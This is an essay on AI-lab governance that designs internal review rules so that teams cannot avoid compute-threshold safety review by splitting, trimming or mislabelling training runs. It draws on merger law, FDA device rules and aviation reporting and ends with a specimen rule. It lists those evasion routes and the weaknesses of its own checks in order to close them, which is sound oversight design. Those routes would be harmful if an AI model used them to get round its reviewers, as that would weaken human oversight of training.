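No list of forbidden arrangements will cover everything a team might invent. American merger law addresses this with a general anti-avoidance rule. The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to notify the government of acquisitions above a certain size and wait before completing them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), or 16 CFR 801.90, officials must disregard any transaction or device used for the purpose of avoiding the Act. They must apply the Act to "the substance of the transaction", as quoted in HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction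 for Avoidance* (2026).

In the 1980s, when the threshold was $15 million, some investors stayed below it by having an investment bank buy part of the shares. The investor could later demand those shares, and the bank could require the investor to buy them. The government treated the bank as the investor's agent, added their purchases together and obtained settlements. In another case, the British company Beazer bought $14.8 million of a target's shares while a partnership it had formed with two financial institutions bought more. Beazer paid a $760,000 penalty.

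Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical business is closer to a split training run. Toshiba needed the money by the end of March 2016, too soon for a review. Canon paid $6.1 billion for a nonvoting share and options on the ordinary shares, while a company created for the deal briefly held the voting shares. Canon exercised the options in December, after the government had cleared the deal. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explained that the rule covers arrangements that delay a filing as well as those that eliminate it. In 2019 the two companies agreed to pay $2.5 million each, together less than 0.1 percent of the price. That seems a weak deterrent when a company urgently needs billions.

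The FTC decides whether parties had a purpose of avoiding or delaying the filing by asking whether they would have chosen the same structure without the duty to file and wait. A good reason for the deal as a whole is not enough to justify the structure. Toshiba may have had a legitimate need for cash, but it got the cash sooner only because the structure delayed the filing. The rule's statement of purpose, quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *The FTC Explains How It Determines Whether a Transaction Is Structured*, shows that reasons other than avoidance still matter as evidence. A structure chosen for a tax benefit unrelated to the filing does not break the rule just because it also delays the filing.

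Asking only whether a team would have done the same without the review would catch too much, because it would also catch a team that trims its run to 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP to stay under a threshold of 10²⁴. HSF Kramer, a law firm, argues that companies may price a deal just below the filing threshold, even expressly to avoid filing, because the purchase really is below the threshold. By the same reasoning, a trimmed run needs no review but a split one does, because only the split model has received more than 10²⁴ FLOP. HSF Kramer also considers it lawful to buy shares up to the threshold, stop, and buy the rest only after clearance. A team could likewise do half of its training and wait for the review before continuing.

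An intent test can reach arrangements nobody foresaw, such as Canon's options, which few rule writers would have predicted, but people can't be sure in advance what it covers. In December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion for a nonexclusive license to the technology of Groq, another chip designer, and hired many of its key employees. The companies filed no notification, because the FTC's merger office does not treat such a license as an asset and hiring does not count as an acquisition. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested in March 2026 that the deal might be avoidance. HSF Kramer replies that it had real economic substance and that Groq stayed in business, free to license its technology to others. The government can investigate such a deal even when the companies do not have to file.

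HSF Kramer argues persuasively that an intent test shouldn't turn every deal that avoids a filing into an offense. But if the senators are right about how much Nvidia gained by hiring Groq's staff, the gap is in the definition of an acquisition, and officials could close it without proving anyone's motive. Similarly, a laboratory can use a lineage count to cover ordinary splitting whatever the team intended, and needs an intent test only for unusual arrangements. A team caught by that test should first have to undergo the review it missed, and should be penalized only if it knew what it was avoiding.

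### Small changes to medical devices

A lineage that has passed review can still change a good deal through small updates. American regulators face the same problem with medical devices. For many devices, the manufacturer must submit a notification called a 510(k) and get clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sales begin. The manufacturer needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

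FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) tells manufacturers to compare each changed device with the most recently cleared version, not the latest modified one. They should consider simultaneous changes both separately and together. A manufacturer may make small changes without a new submission, provided it documents each one, but must submit once their cumulative effect becomes significant. Any new submission should also describe earlier changes that did not need clearance but would have belonged in the original submission. The guidance excludes software, which FDA covers separately.

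An AI laboratory can use the same baseline for updates, as in the earlier example of a trigger based on effective compute. If it required a new review once later training had added a total of more than 10 percent to the reviewed model's computation, a team whose updates each added 2.5 percent would need a new review at the fifth update.

The amount of computation used in a small update is a poor guide to what the update can do, so another part of FDA's approach would help. If routine tests of a changed device give unexpected results, the manufacturer should reconsider its decision not to submit the change for review. Similarly, an AI team should reconsider its decision to skip review if a minor update produces a surprising jump in test scores.

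When FDA issued an earlier version of the guidance in 2011, manufacturers fought it, claiming that it would multiply the number of submissions. Congress forced FDA to withdraw it the following year, which the law firm Sidley (2017) calls an extraordinary step. Whether or not the claim was right, the episode shows that companies will resist a rule for small changes if they expect to submit nearly all of them. FDA said that it did not intend the 2017 version to change policy significantly.

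### Advance answers, corrections and protected reports

A team that is unsure whether a run needs review should be able to ask in advance. The answer protects honest teams from later accusations, and asking requires the team to describe its plans. An answer that applies to a whole category is risky. In 2003 the FTC's merger staff advised that special dividends, one-time payments to a company's shareholders, never counted as avoidance devices. The staff withdrew that advice in *Seeing the Whole Picture on Avoidance Devices* (2020) because they wanted to look at each transaction as a whole. A laboratory would do better to answer for one run, based on the facts the team describes, and to let the answer lapse if those facts change.

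Voluntary correction lets people report mistakes they discover later. An engineer who finds that a run used 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 9.9 × 10²³ has little reason to report it if the penalty is the same as for being caught. The US Federal Aviation Administration partly solves this problem for pilots by generally imposing no penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days to a safety program run by NASA. The number of reports is weak evidence of how well this incentive works, because it doesn't show how many violations go unreported.

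When a team corrects its own record, the laboratory should waive the penalty but still require the review. Otherwise, a team could skip the review, wait to see whether the model was any good, and correct the record only if someone became suspicious. The waiver should apply only if the team makes the correction before reviewers start asking questions.

Colleagues often know about evasion before reviewers do. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of that law, but it may not protect someone who reports a breach of a purely internal rule. The laboratory would therefore need its own protection against retaliation and a way for employees to report to someone outside the team's chain of command.

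Outside assessors could give employees another, limited channel for reporting split runs. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations to examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. An engineer could therefore point the assessors to the logs of a split run, even if they could not publish the engineer's account.

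Reviewers need reliable records to check such accounts. OpenAI's September guidelines for reinforcement learning recommend storing transcripts of what AI agents did in a form that nobody can edit later, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A laboratory could store its list of starting checkpoints the same way. The guidelines also call for a staff member who wasn't involved in the training team's safety case to look for flaws in it and argue against it in a "dissent report", to which the training team must respond (Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026)).

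### The burden on exploratory research

Every safeguard takes time from research, including safety research. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI said in August 2026 that stricter security for its training environments had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. It moved safety and alignment work to the secured environments first. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements, which include safety cases and stronger evidence of good behavior during training, slow its model releases. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which did not say how much research it gave up.

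Requiring a written plan for each experiment could burden small, speculative experiments the most. A researcher who wants to try fifty ideas in a month will not write fifty plans, and may try only the ten that seem easiest to defend. The loss would be hard to notice because nobody keeps a list of experiments that researchers decided not to run.

A laboratory can avoid most of this by having software record each run's size and starting checkpoint. One short description should be enough for a group of related runs, such as an ablation study. Reviewers can also limit random checks of the smallest runs to a few dozen a year. So few checks would detect evasion among those runs only if it were fairly common. That is acceptable if none of the models can do much harm and the lineage count includes any that later become part of a larger model.

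### A specimen rule

The following internal rule combines these measures. It is an illustration, and no laboratory has tested it.

1. **Counting.** The laboratory adds up all training computation in a model's lineage. Software records the starting checkpoints in a log that nobody can edit.
2. **Review.** Review begins at a lineage total of 5 × 10²³ FLOP and takes one hour for every 10²² FLOP above that, up to 200 hours. Reviewers work while the model trains. Isolation and monitoring depend on what the model can do and must be in place before the run starts.
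3. **Exploratory runs.** A team may postpone the review if it writes down its question, its comparison and what it will do after a good or bad result. The review becomes due as soon as release is a planned outcome, and reviewers must finish it before anyone outside the research team uses the model or its output.
4. **Updates.** After a review, the team compares every new version with the reviewed one. Additional training of more than 10 percent, or an unexpected jump in test scores, requires another review.
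5. **Checks.** Reviewers check one in five postponed runs and a small random sample of the rest. A flag allows them to ask questions. They may stop a run only if they find that the team skipped a required review or that the run is dangerous.
6. **Unusual arrangements.** If the training as a whole exceeds the starting point and the team would not have arranged it that way without the review, reviewers treat it as one run. They impose a penalty only if the team knew it was avoiding review.
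7. **Questions and corrections.** Reviewers answer questions about a planned run within two working days. A team that reports its own mistake before an inquiry begins pays no penalty but must still complete the review.

The planned run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would need 70 hours of review, or about nine working days, during training. The three ways of avoiding the old rule now lead to these results:

| What the team does | Under the old rule | Under the specimen rule |
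|---|---|---|
| Trims the run to 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP | No review | 49 hours |
| Splits it into two jobs of 6 × 10²³ FLOP | No review | 10 hours for the first job and 60 for the second |
| Calls it exploratory but plans to release it | No review | 70 hours, due from the start because release is planned |

Trimming saves 21 hours of review, or $10,500 if each hour costs the team $500, but the smaller run loses about $35,000 in net value. The team would do better to shorten its run by about 3 percent and accept the review. Splitting saves nothing, because the first job's total counts toward the second's.

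The false label could delay the product. If the team declares its plans, the review happens during training and may finish by the time the run ends. If the team calls the run exploratory and nobody notices, the 70 hours of review begin only when the product group asks for the model. The team also faces a one in five chance of being checked in the meantime. An ablation study of twelve separate runs of 10²³ FLOP needs no review, because every model in it is far below the size at which review starts.

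A team could still copy a checkpoint outside the log and claim that it trained the product from scratch. Reviewers would probably notice if the model performed far better than its logged computation could explain, but they could miss a small omission. The rule also depends on managers letting reviewers delay a launch. If the person who enforces it has a bonus tied to the launch date, the laboratory has moved the incentive to avoid review from the team to its management.
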